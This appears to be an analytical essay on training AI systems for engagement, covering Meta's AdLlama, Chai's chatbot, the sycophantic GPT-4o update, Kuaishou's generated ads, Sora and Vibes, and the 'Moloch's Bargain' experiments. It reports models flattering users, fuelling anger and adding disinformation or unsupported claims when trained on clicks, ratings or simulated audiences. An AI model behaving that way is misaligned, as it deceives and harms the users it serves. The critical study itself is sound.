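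AdLlama's training objective doesn't directly penalize false claims, which is a serious omission. If the model invented a half-price sale for a bookstore's ad, more people would probably click. The KL penalty would help only if the original model rarely invented sales. There is no evidence that AdLlama did this, but in later experiments, language models trained to win over simulated audiences became more deceptive.

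Advertisers had to select each AI-written text before Facebook showed it. A bookseller, for example, would presumably reject an ad for a sale that didn't exist, because customers would turn up expecting it and be angry. This check protects less well against mild exaggeration, since the bookseller also wants clicks and may welcome a livelier description.

AdLlama's training was also limited to one round, on records of ads that people had written. It never learned from the public's response to its own ads, so it could not pick up new tactics by testing them. Jiang and colleagues propose repeated rounds as the next step, writing that the model could then adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some by trying formats that do not appear in the historical data. That would probably make the ads more effective. It would also make the model more likely to find ways of getting clicks that don't help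 the customer, because training for clicks doesn't include the sense of what is acceptable that people apply when writing most ads, unless somebody adds it.

They also suggest using the method for customer support, online learning and public health campaigns. The risk would depend on the metric. A student who learns more will usually do better on a well-designed test, so test scores are a much better target for teaching material than the time students spend on it.

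### What Meta has built since

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to fully automate advertising by the end of 2026. A business would supply a product image or web address and a budget, and Meta's AI would handle everything else, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. This would include deciding who should see the ad, according to eWeek's *Meta to Fully Automate Ad Creation in 'Redefinition’ of Industry, Says Zuckerberg*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted any business to be able to simply tell Meta its objective.

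In June 2026, Meta announced a tool that comes close to this, initially for selected advertisers. It shows a business which of its ads are performing well, generates new ads based on them and tests the results. Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026) quotes Meta as calling this "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta was also extending Text Generation to the words inside images, with suggestions based on past ad performance. More than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools. Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) adds that since October, advertisers have been able to set up campaigns by conversation and turn still images into video ads.

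With Meta's June tool, the results of AI-generated ads can now influence the next ones, which did not happen in AdLlama's single round of training. The tool might train a model on clicks, or it might show a language model a shop's most successful ads and ask for more like them, which would be selection by software.

Advertisers may also see less of what they are paying for. PPC Land describes a plan for Meta's AI to use product data, such as titles and prices, to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. A shop owner can read five versions of a text before approving them, but not a different ad for every customer. Hale (2026) writes in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers will only need to provide context and guidance. A fixed list of correct prices would prevent some errors, but an ad could still mislead in other ways.

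Meta's AI has already changed some ads without the advertisers' approval. Meta enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in an AI image tool without its consent, and an ad with a distorted bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week, according to PPC Land. In October, the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an AI-generated illustration in an ad that its own staff had designed. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Bookshop.org's complaint that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad without its knowledge. Exverus, an advertising agency, said that Meta's AI had translated text and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had turned the features on.

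That same month, Meta was preparing new terms that would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI creates or changes in their ads, including through features that Meta itself switches on. After publishers complained about another part of the terms, on copying material from websites, Meta postponed them from October 30 to November 20 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*). It then paused them, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). It seems unreasonable to hold advertisers solely responsible for changes they don't know about. Meta is testing an approval process for changes to ads, which would help if advertisers had to use it before an ad ran.

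Meta also has some evidence about sales. In April 2026, it ran a study of more than 1 million campaigns using randomized experiments, and estimated that a dollar of advertising brought in an average of $4.13 in revenue, 25% more than in 2022. Revenue is a much better measure of what advertisers want than CTR. But the estimate covers Meta's whole advertising system, which also became better at choosing who sees each ad, so it can't show what AI-written text contributed. Revenue also doesn't show whether customers were happy with what they bought.

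### Choosing replies that prolong a conversation

No one reviews a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. If a company selects those replies for engagement, the only human check on them is the user's reaction.

In early 2023, Chai Research, which runs a platform for casual conversation with chatbots, trained a reward model on labels that software derived from users' behavior. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot generated sample replies and software rejected those that the reward model scored low. The underlying language model, GPT-J, did not change.

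The company tested the system on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and user retention (the share of people who keep coming back) rose by more than 30%. These effects are large, particularly next to AdLlama's 6.7%, though 70% was the best result, not a typical one. GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters and was very weak by current standards. Similar gains may be much harder to get with a better model, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

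Conversation length is an ambiguous measure of a chatbot's value to users. People may write more messages because they are enjoying themselves, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, or because it ends every reply with a question that feels rude to ignore. Retention is better evidence of value, since people tend to abandon a product that annoys them. But a company that measures retention would also record a success if a lonely person returned every evening to a chatbot that left them less inclined to call a friend.

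Irvine and colleagues planned to go further with a "data fly-wheel", which would alternately train the language model and the reward model on the latest conversations. This would train on the metric in repeated rounds, as Meta's researchers later proposed for ads.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

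OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, as Meta did with AdLlama, but combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

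A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

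The numbers are invented, but they show why an update can go wrong even if each part seems harmless. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight toward signals that favor flattery, training still favors the honest reply after either change alone, but favors the flattering one after both. OpenAI similarly said that its changes had each looked beneficial but may have made the model more flattering when combined. Its other changes included better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

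Saying that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem is therefore too simple. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It does not describe retraining the model without them, which would be the most direct way to test this. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own training.

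A thumbs-up is a deliberate sign of approval, as are the likes that Milli, Belli and Hardt prefer to clicks. But users can only rate an answer based on what they know at the time. Someone who asks about a business plan and is told it is brilliant may sincerely approve of the answer, then lose their savings a year later, and the rating will reflect only the approval.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

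Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, rather than harm to users whom a chatbot flatters into bad decisions. Researchers at the company were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

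It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because it had just trained the model to get better ratings, good ratings showed that the training had worked but were weak evidence that the replies were better for people. Meta's test of AdLlama has the same weakness, because Meta used CTR both to train the model and to judge it.

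Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to decide whether to trust these impressions or the favorable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision was understandable, since an A/B test represents far more people than a few employees do, and vague unease is a poor reason to cancel most products. But the testers could judge things that the ratings left out. When a model has been optimized for a metric, that metric is no longer an independent check on it, so a careful person's objection deserves more weight than usual.

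The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was revising its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and it planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's behavior. YouTube had made a similar change when it went from counting clicks to asking viewers what they had enjoyed. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, because some people discover only later that the advice they got was bad. But it is still a proxy, and a person can stay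 satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side. More user control might make the problem worse for people who would choose to hear only agreement.

A few days later, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

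The most useful of these commitments is probably to block a release based on human judgment even when an A/B test looks good. A sycophancy test will catch the fault OpenAI now knows about, but the next model trained on user ratings may please people in some other way that nobody has thought to measure. Volunteers are less likely to catch it, because people who enjoy flattery in ChatGPT will probably enjoy it in an early version too.

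## Platforms that generate the video themselves

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, now generates videos, so far only advertisements, using predictions of what each user will respond to. Its researchers Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Recommendation as Generation*. They believe it is the first production system at this scale to combine recommendation with personalized video generation. Other researchers had been working on the idea for some time. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 200 papers on generative models in recommender systems and lists personalized content creation among the newer uses.

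### From a user's history to a finished ad

Kuaishou's system uses short codes, which both the recommender and the generator can use, to specify a video that may not exist yet, whereas an ordinary recommender picks from existing videos.

1. *Encoding.* A model describes each existing video with eight code numbers, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. Four of them stand for content, such as the product and topic, and four for style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. The first number in each set gives a rough description, and the other three refine it.
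2. *Prediction.* A second model takes a user's age, gender, region, device and past behavior, and predicts the codes of videos that the user will respond to. This takes about a tenth of a second.
3. *Instructions.* A language model turns the codes, along with information about the advertised product, into a plan for each shot, including the scene, camera movement and pacing. It learned to do this from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos.
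4. *Production.* Three AI agents plan the visuals, then the speech and music, then the subtitles, effects and prompts to buy. All three are the same language model with different instructions, and they use separate tools to produce the footage and sound. They can review and revise the video up to twice. The whole step takes about three minutes.

One of the paper's examples is a woman between 25 and 34 who is interested in baby care, household essentials and good value. For her, the system might predict codes for a warm, slow-paced video about diapers, then generate that video for whichever brand is advertising.

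Three minutes is much too long to make someone wait mid-feed, and making one video for each of 400 million users, one after another, would take about 2,300 years. The system therefore generates videos in advance and stores them under their codes. If it has a video with the right content and style, it shows that one. If only the content matches, it shows that video and schedules a version in the missing style. If no video has the right content, it shows the closest one available and adds the missing one to the queue.

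The woman in the example may therefore never see the video that her history prompted, but the next person with the same predicted codes will see it. A "personalized" video here is one made for a combination of predicted interests that thousands of people may share.

### What the training rewards

Kuaishou trains the predictor, the instruction model and the agents with reinforcement learning, as Meta did with AdLlama. In simplified form, each candidate output gets a score:

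score = user feedback − λ₁ × shortfall in interest match − λ₂ × shortfall in quality

Training maximizes user feedback, which includes clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Because this feedback is rare and arrives late, Kuaishou adds estimates from reward models, which are the models that already rank videos on the platform.

Interest match measures how closely the instructions and the finished video fit the predicted codes. It can detect that a diaper ad turned out to be mostly about kitchens, but not that the prediction itself was wrong, since a diaper ad made for someone without children would still match its codes.

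The quality score comes from models that assess whether the picture is attractive and moves coherently, whether the speech and music fit it, and whether the subtitles, highlights and clickable elements work well with it.

Match and quality each have a minimum score. A video loses points for falling below either minimum but gains none for exceeding it. For the agents, Cheng and colleagues set both minimums at 1.1 standard deviations above the average score from before this training. If the scores follow a bell curve, a video has to score higher than about 86% of the earlier ones on each measure to avoid losing points.

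The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically, increasing when too many videos fall short and decreasing when they comply. Suppose the minimum quality is 0.7, and two versions of an ad both match the predicted interests. Version A scores 1.0 for feedback and 0.6 for quality, while version B scores 0.8 for feedback and 0.9 for quality. If λ₂ is 1, A loses 0.1 points and still beats B by 0.9 to 0.8. If λ₂ has risen to 3, A loses 0.3 points and B wins by 0.8 to 0.7. The researchers don't have to guess the weights in advance, and once the videos are good enough, training can focus on feedback.

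The score doesn't measure whether an ad is true or good for the person who sees it. Including purchases makes the score better than one based on clicks alone, because people think harder before they spend money. But an ad that exaggerates how much a diaper absorbs can increase both clicks and purchases, and the paper doesn't mention refunds or complaints. Giving the agents correct product information should prevent some false claims, but it doesn't penalize any that still appear.

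The researchers' separate evaluation has the same gap. They had three AI models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, grade the videos as a professional evaluator of short-video ads would. The criteria include a strong hook, for which the prompt suggests "pain-point, suspense, benefit-first, or contrast design", and the urgency of the call to action. Another test marks down "hallucinated content", but it compares the video with the instructions, not with the product, so a video that faithfully repeated a false claim from the instructions would get full marks.

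Twenty human judges also compared the agents' videos with those from a simpler production process. They preferred the agents' videos 52.9% of the time and the others 34.4% of the time, a smaller lead than the AI judges gave them (70.1% to 28.7%). The human judges included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, and the paper doesn't mention any ordinary viewers. Advertising clients can tell whether an ad is well made, but they are poor judges of whether it would annoy or mislead the people it targets.

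The researchers also tested the effect of adding the quality and interest rewards, but they kept user feedback in every test. They therefore don't report how training on feedback, the main objective, changed the videos, such as whether it made the hooks more alarming or the promises bigger.

### What the A/B test showed

Kuaishou tested the system on its live advertising platform and measured revenue. Both recommenders in this table only select existing ads. The older one ranks them, and the generative one predicts codes that it uses to find them.

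| System | Revenue compared with the older recommender | Revenue compared with the generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender | +3.526% | – |
| With separate codes for content and style | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| With generated videos and the full reward training | +5.462% | +1.870% |

Nearly half of the 1.87% gain highlighted in the abstract came from the new codes, before the system had generated any videos. The generated videos and the reward training together added about 0.96%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.87% to video generation, which is inconsistent with their own table. Even 0.96% may be too high for the videos alone, because the reward training also applies to the model that predicts what each user will respond to.

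The paper gives no margin of error, test length or number of users. A platform this large can measure small differences precisely, so the gain is probably real, but readers can't check. The paper also doesn't report what share of the ads shown were generated, so the improvement per ad could be large or marginal. To raise total revenue by 0.96%, generated ads would have had to earn roughly 48% more than the ones they replaced if they made up 2% of ads shown, but only about 1% more if they made up all of them.

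On a hypothetical $10 billion of annual advertising revenue, a 0.96% gain would still be worth $96 million, minus the cost of making the videos, which the researchers don't report. That much money is a strong reason to continue, even though no individual user would notice the difference.

### The interests that existing videos miss

Cheng and colleagues reasonably argue that a recommender can only offer the best of what exists, which may not be very good for someone with unusual or changing interests. For example, a man who keeps tropical fish in a tiny apartment might like to see a quiet filter running in a room like his, but no company would pay a film crew to make that video for him.

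The revenue test doesn't show that the gain came from people like him. Generated ads could also earn more by using stronger hooks on people whose interests existing ads already served. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by comparing users with rare interests to users with common ones, but they report only the total.

The system may also be less able to discover missed interests than the argument implies. It learned its codes from existing videos and learned to predict them from people's reactions to such videos. It can combine the content of one video with the style of another, which may be enough for the man with the fish. But it has much less evidence to draw on when someone would enjoy a kind of video that nobody has made.

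### One company as producer, distributor and judge

In the earlier cases, someone outside the platform usually decided what to make or publish. A Facebook spammer chose to try another leaf train, and an advertiser could reject AdLlama's suggestions. At Kuaishou, an advertiser still supplies the product, but the company's software determines what the video looks like and who sees it, and the company defines success. The paper doesn't mention an advertiser or reviewer approving the finished video, though Kuaishou may have such a step.

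A platform that makes its own videos has more reason than an outside uploader to avoid misleading or annoying people, because it bears more of the loss when viewers leave. But its software will account for that loss only if the company measures it. Kuaishou's feedback score counts purchases but not whether people still use the app a month later.

More worryingly, the generator learns from the same kind of ranking models that help decide which videos people see. Suppose those models overestimate how many people will click on ads that open with a crying baby. An outside uploader might never discover this error, but the generator's training effectively searches for it, because ads with crying babies earn a higher score. The ranking models then give those ads more exposure than they deserve. New data should correct the mistake in time, since real users won't click as often as predicted. But if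 people do click because a crying baby is hard to ignore, the data will show that the ads work, and viewers who hate them have no separate way to register that in the score.

Kuaishou also describes its system as a closed loop, in which it continuously trains the predictor on new user behavior and periodically updates the instruction model and agents. This is much closer to the repeated training that Meta's researchers proposed for AdLlama than to the single round they carried out. The training changes the language models that plan the videos, but Kuaishou doesn't say in the paper that it also changes the models that draw the frames. The system therefore learns from engagement mainly what to show and how to present it.

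Platforms usually control mass-produced video by penalizing the accounts that post it, but this doesn't work when the platform generates the video itself. Outsiders would have to persuade the company to change a system that earns it money, or a regulator would have to require the change.

However, a willing company could fix its own generator far more easily than it could reform thousands of anonymous uploaders. Kuaishou could add a penalty for unsupported product claims, which would affect every later video. It could also label its AI-generated videos without the detection software that TikTok relies on, because it knows which ones it made.

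The system currently makes ads, which people generally see between the videos they came for, and its feedback score doesn't directly reward keeping anyone on the app longer. The test is therefore evidence that generating videos from users' data can raise revenue, but not that it makes a feed more compulsive. Cheng and colleagues plan to speed up the agents until the system can generate videos on the spot. They also designed it to work without product information, so it could make ordinary videos too.

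### Two feeds of nothing but AI video

Meta and OpenAI tried a less automated version in September 2025, when each launched a feed of entirely AI-generated video. Each company supplied the generator and controlled the ranking, but users decided what to make.

Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) described Vibes as a feed inside the Meta AI app. Users could make a short video from a prompt, or change the style or music of one from the feed, then post it to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. Meta said the feed would become more personalized over time. It mentioned no safeguards against compulsive use in the announcement.

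OpenAI launched its Sora app shortly afterward, on September 30. At first it was invitation-only and limited to the United States and Canada, and it showed ten-second clips in a feed much like TikTok's, according to Platformer. Its most popular feature let people record their face and voice once and then appear in their own or their friends' videos.

OpenAI was much more open about the risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post, *Sora 2*, that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) listed several safeguards:

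- The company said it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed, and had designed the app to maximize creation instead of consumption.
- Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted to see.
- The app would periodically ask people about their well-being and offer to adjust their feed.
- Teenagers had a default limit on how many videos they could see per day, which parents could change.
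- The only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand was too high.

The last point may have been the most important, because a company that sells no advertising gains less from each extra minute of viewing. It was also the easiest to reverse, and OpenAI promised only to announce any change.

Creation is in some ways a better target than watch time, since making a video takes more thought than letting one play. But it is also a form of engagement because, as Gizmodo pointed out, people who are creating are spending time in the app. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) shows that the ranking could use views, likes, comments and remixes (new versions that users made of someone else's video), as well as a user's ChatGPT history, to predict what that person would like to see and build on. A count of remixes doesn't distinguish a clip that people remixed because it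 was inventive from one they remixed because it showed a celebrity in a humiliating situation.

According to the summary of *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the people behind Sora, nearly 100% of users created something on their first day and 70% did so when they returned. This suggests that people used the app to make videos as well as watch them. But the figures don't show how people divided their time, because someone who makes one clip and then watches 200 counts as a creator. The 70% also excludes everyone who never came back.

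Altman proposed a much better test than views and remixes, which don't measure whether users benefit. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora, and that OpenAI would change the app if they didn't, or discontinue it if it couldn't fix the problem. A survey of current users would still miss those who had quit because they disliked the app, and people can be wrong about what has improved their lives. Altman also made an exception for anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", saying Sora would help them do it.

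### Why Sora closed and Vibes continued

OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora before that could be tested much. The app passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT, and was for a time the top free app in Apple's store, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Users made deepfakes of living and dead celebrities, and after criticism OpenAI required consent. MacRumors says these restrictions reduced interest in the app. If so, part of the early enthusiasm for creating videos came from deepfakes made without consent, which the app should not have allowed.

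OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026, a week before the app turned six months old. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists April 26 as the last day for the app and website, and September 24 as the date outside developers lose access.

An OpenAI spokesperson explained the shutdown by telling Engadget that the company was focusing its work as demand for computing power grew (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a significant amount of that power while OpenAI was prioritizing business products. Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* adds that Sora's downloads had kept falling.

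Some later coverage suggested a different motive for closing Sora. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said in July he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The report appears under a headline claiming that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but according to the article's summary, Sora closed because it used too much computing power. The closure is therefore not evidence that Sora was addictive or that OpenAI had carried out Altman's promise. It isn't evidence that the safeguards worked either, since people may have left because the novelty wore off.

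A platform that owns the generator has to pay to make its users' videos, as OpenAI did with Sora. TikTok pays nothing to make the AI videos that people post there. At the prices Stanusch and colleagues used, a ten-second clip would cost between 80 cents and $4. OpenAI presumably paid less than that to run its own model, but it gave the clips away and showed no ads, and a joke between two friends might get only a few views. Kuaishou can show one stored video to many people and earn money each time, so advertising is a much more practical place to start.

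Sora may return in another form. The Information reported on OpenAI's plans for the model in October, in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. According to a Chinese account of the report (杨, 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*), OpenAI was discussing transferring the model to a startup founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The startup would sell tools to professional filmmakers, so the social feed would not come back. The two sides had not agreed on terms.

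Vibes has lasted longer. According to TechBriefly (2026), Meta began testing it as a separate app in February 2026 and cited "strong early traction" but gave no user numbers. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* still described the separate app in July. According to another Meta help page, the company can use people's interactions with its AI products to personalize content and ads, depending on the region.

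Meta has also said that it wants to generate content for individual users, as Kuaishou does. In January, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that Meta's apps would soon have an AI that could "even generate great personalized content for you" (Fortune, 2026). On its first-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) said that such content would help people achieve their goals. In July, it introduced its own image and video generators. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* says that the image model draws on Instagram for social context.

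Helping people achieve their goals would be a much better objective than clicks. It is also harder to measure, because someone who wants to get fit may watch exercise videos every evening without exercising. Zuckerberg had earlier told investors that Meta would build its AI feeds on the success of its recommended feeds, according to 404 Media. Those feeds favor posts that increase engagement and time on the site. If Meta judges its personalized videos by the same measures, it will count time spent watching exercise videos as a success, whether or not the viewer exercises.

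## Experiments on what training for engagement does to a model

Neither Meta nor Kuaishou reported whether training on users' reactions had made its ads less truthful. Researchers have looked for this effect in smaller experiments, mostly with AI models standing in for the public. The most direct test is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then counted how often the models made things up. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch represents competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

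### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They told the models to stick to the facts. For example, they asked for posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

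The audience was 20 personas, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The personas came from a dataset of character descriptions, and the two printed in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The model in training wrote two versions of each text, and each persona chose one and explained the choice. El and Zou tried two ways of learning from this:

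- *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the version that most personas chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The losing version goes unused.
- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each persona said. An explanation can show which part of a pitch worked, while a vote covers the whole text.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. Qwen trained with text feedback won about 57.5% of the social media contests. The abstract calls this a "7.5% engagement boost", but the figure is how far the win rate exceeds 50%, in percentage points, not a 7.5% increase in likes. Posts on a real feed do not compete in pairs, so nobody knows how many extra likes this win rate would bring.

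A more capable model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for five kinds of bad behavior. The table gives the percentage it flagged:

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
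| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Across two models and five measures, nine of the ten combinations got worse. The biggest change was in Qwen's posts, where text feedback raised disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49), an increase of 188.6%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% with text feedback.

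El and Zou report that disinformation in posts rose by an average of 71.1%. This figure is misleading because it is an average of percentage changes from very different starting points. The average share of posts flagged rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of only about 11%. Flagged posts from Qwen rose sharply but were still fewer than those from Llama.

The sales results are weaker still. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation by 14.0%, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other run, so it is hardly evidence that training made Llama misrepresent more.

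### Pairs that do not belong together

The abstract pairs each gain with a harm, as though one had bought the other. Only the social media figures come from the same model and method:

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm for the model and method that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | +14.0% misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | +5.7% |
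| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | +22.3% disinformation, +12.5% populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | +26.2% disinformation, +8.5% populism |
| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | +188.6% disinformation, +16.3% unsafe encouragement (Qwen, text feedback) | The same |

The mismatches don't all exaggerate the problem, since the correct figure for disinformation in speeches is higher than the one in the abstract. But no single model had both the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% increase in deception, though a reader would reasonably assume that one did. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and El and Zou's abstract on the conference website has the same pairs of figures.

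El and Zou also report that performance gains correlated strongly with bad behavior in eight of ten cases. Each correlation rests on at most three points, because there is only one untrained model and two trained versions of it. With so few points, two quantities that both rise after training will nearly always correlate.

### Is a wrong death toll disinformation?

One of the test articles was about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post didn't mention a death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, the post gave the death toll as 80.

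El and Zou call this disinformation and argue that exact figures matter in reporting on a crisis. They do matter, but disinformation normally means a falsehood spread to deceive. Changing "at least 78" to 80 looks more like careless rounding, and it is hard to see why that would make anyone like the post more. "Unsupported number" would be a fairer name.

It would also be a more accurate one, because the judge checked whether a text introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" absent from the source. It would therefore miss an invented quotation but flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. El and Zou compared the judge's answers with human ones on 20 examples for each measure. For disinformation in posts, the answers agreed on 18 of the 20. That agreement is respectable, but 20 examples are far too few to show that the judge can reliably tell a rate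 of 2% from one of 5%.

The Quetta posts suggest a less sinister explanation for the increase. The untrained model didn't give a death toll, so it couldn't get it wrong. If the audience prefers specific details, training will produce posts with more numbers, and therefore more wrong numbers, even if each number is as reliable as before. El and Zou count posts with an unsupported number, not the share of numbers that were wrong, so their results can't settle this. Either way, an account that posts 1,000 stories a month would publish about 31 more posts with unsupported numbers.

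### Other audiences

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, but the side effects were less consistent. Of the 20 results (two models, two methods and five measures), 18 had got worse with the first audience and 13 did with the second. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in posts rose by 9.2% on average, disinformation in speeches did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

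Qwen's posts again reached 4.79% disinformation with this audience, but this time the increase was 77.4% because the untrained model scored 2.70% instead of 1.66%. The untrained model had the same instructions both times and had not been exposed to either audience, so the difference between its two scores is presumably due to chance. Percentage increases are unreliable when the baseline can vary this much by chance.

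Only the sales task included a test with people. Thirty-eight participants looked at pairs of descriptions for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the description from Llama's text-feedback version over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), very close to its result with the simulated audience. The published significance test treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. It is still decent evidence that simulated customers can predict which description people prefer. Participants didn't buy anything, and the result doesn't show that the trained model deceived anyone.

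The experiment also lacks an important control. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but fine-tuning can change a model regardless of the reward. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen posts would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

### What people's reactions teach a model

Two other experiments used reactions from real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The models tried to change their minds, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Persuasion is different from engagement, but a company could optimize for either in the same way.

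The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. Commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which would leave less variation for the reward model to select from.

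Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI and professional fact-checkers assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. The persuasive models won people over mainly by including more facts, or things that sounded like facts. Tailoring arguments to each person had an effect of less than one point. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to rely on information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. This fits the less sinister explanation of the Quetta post, although a model that has to supply 25 claims may also start using worse ones.

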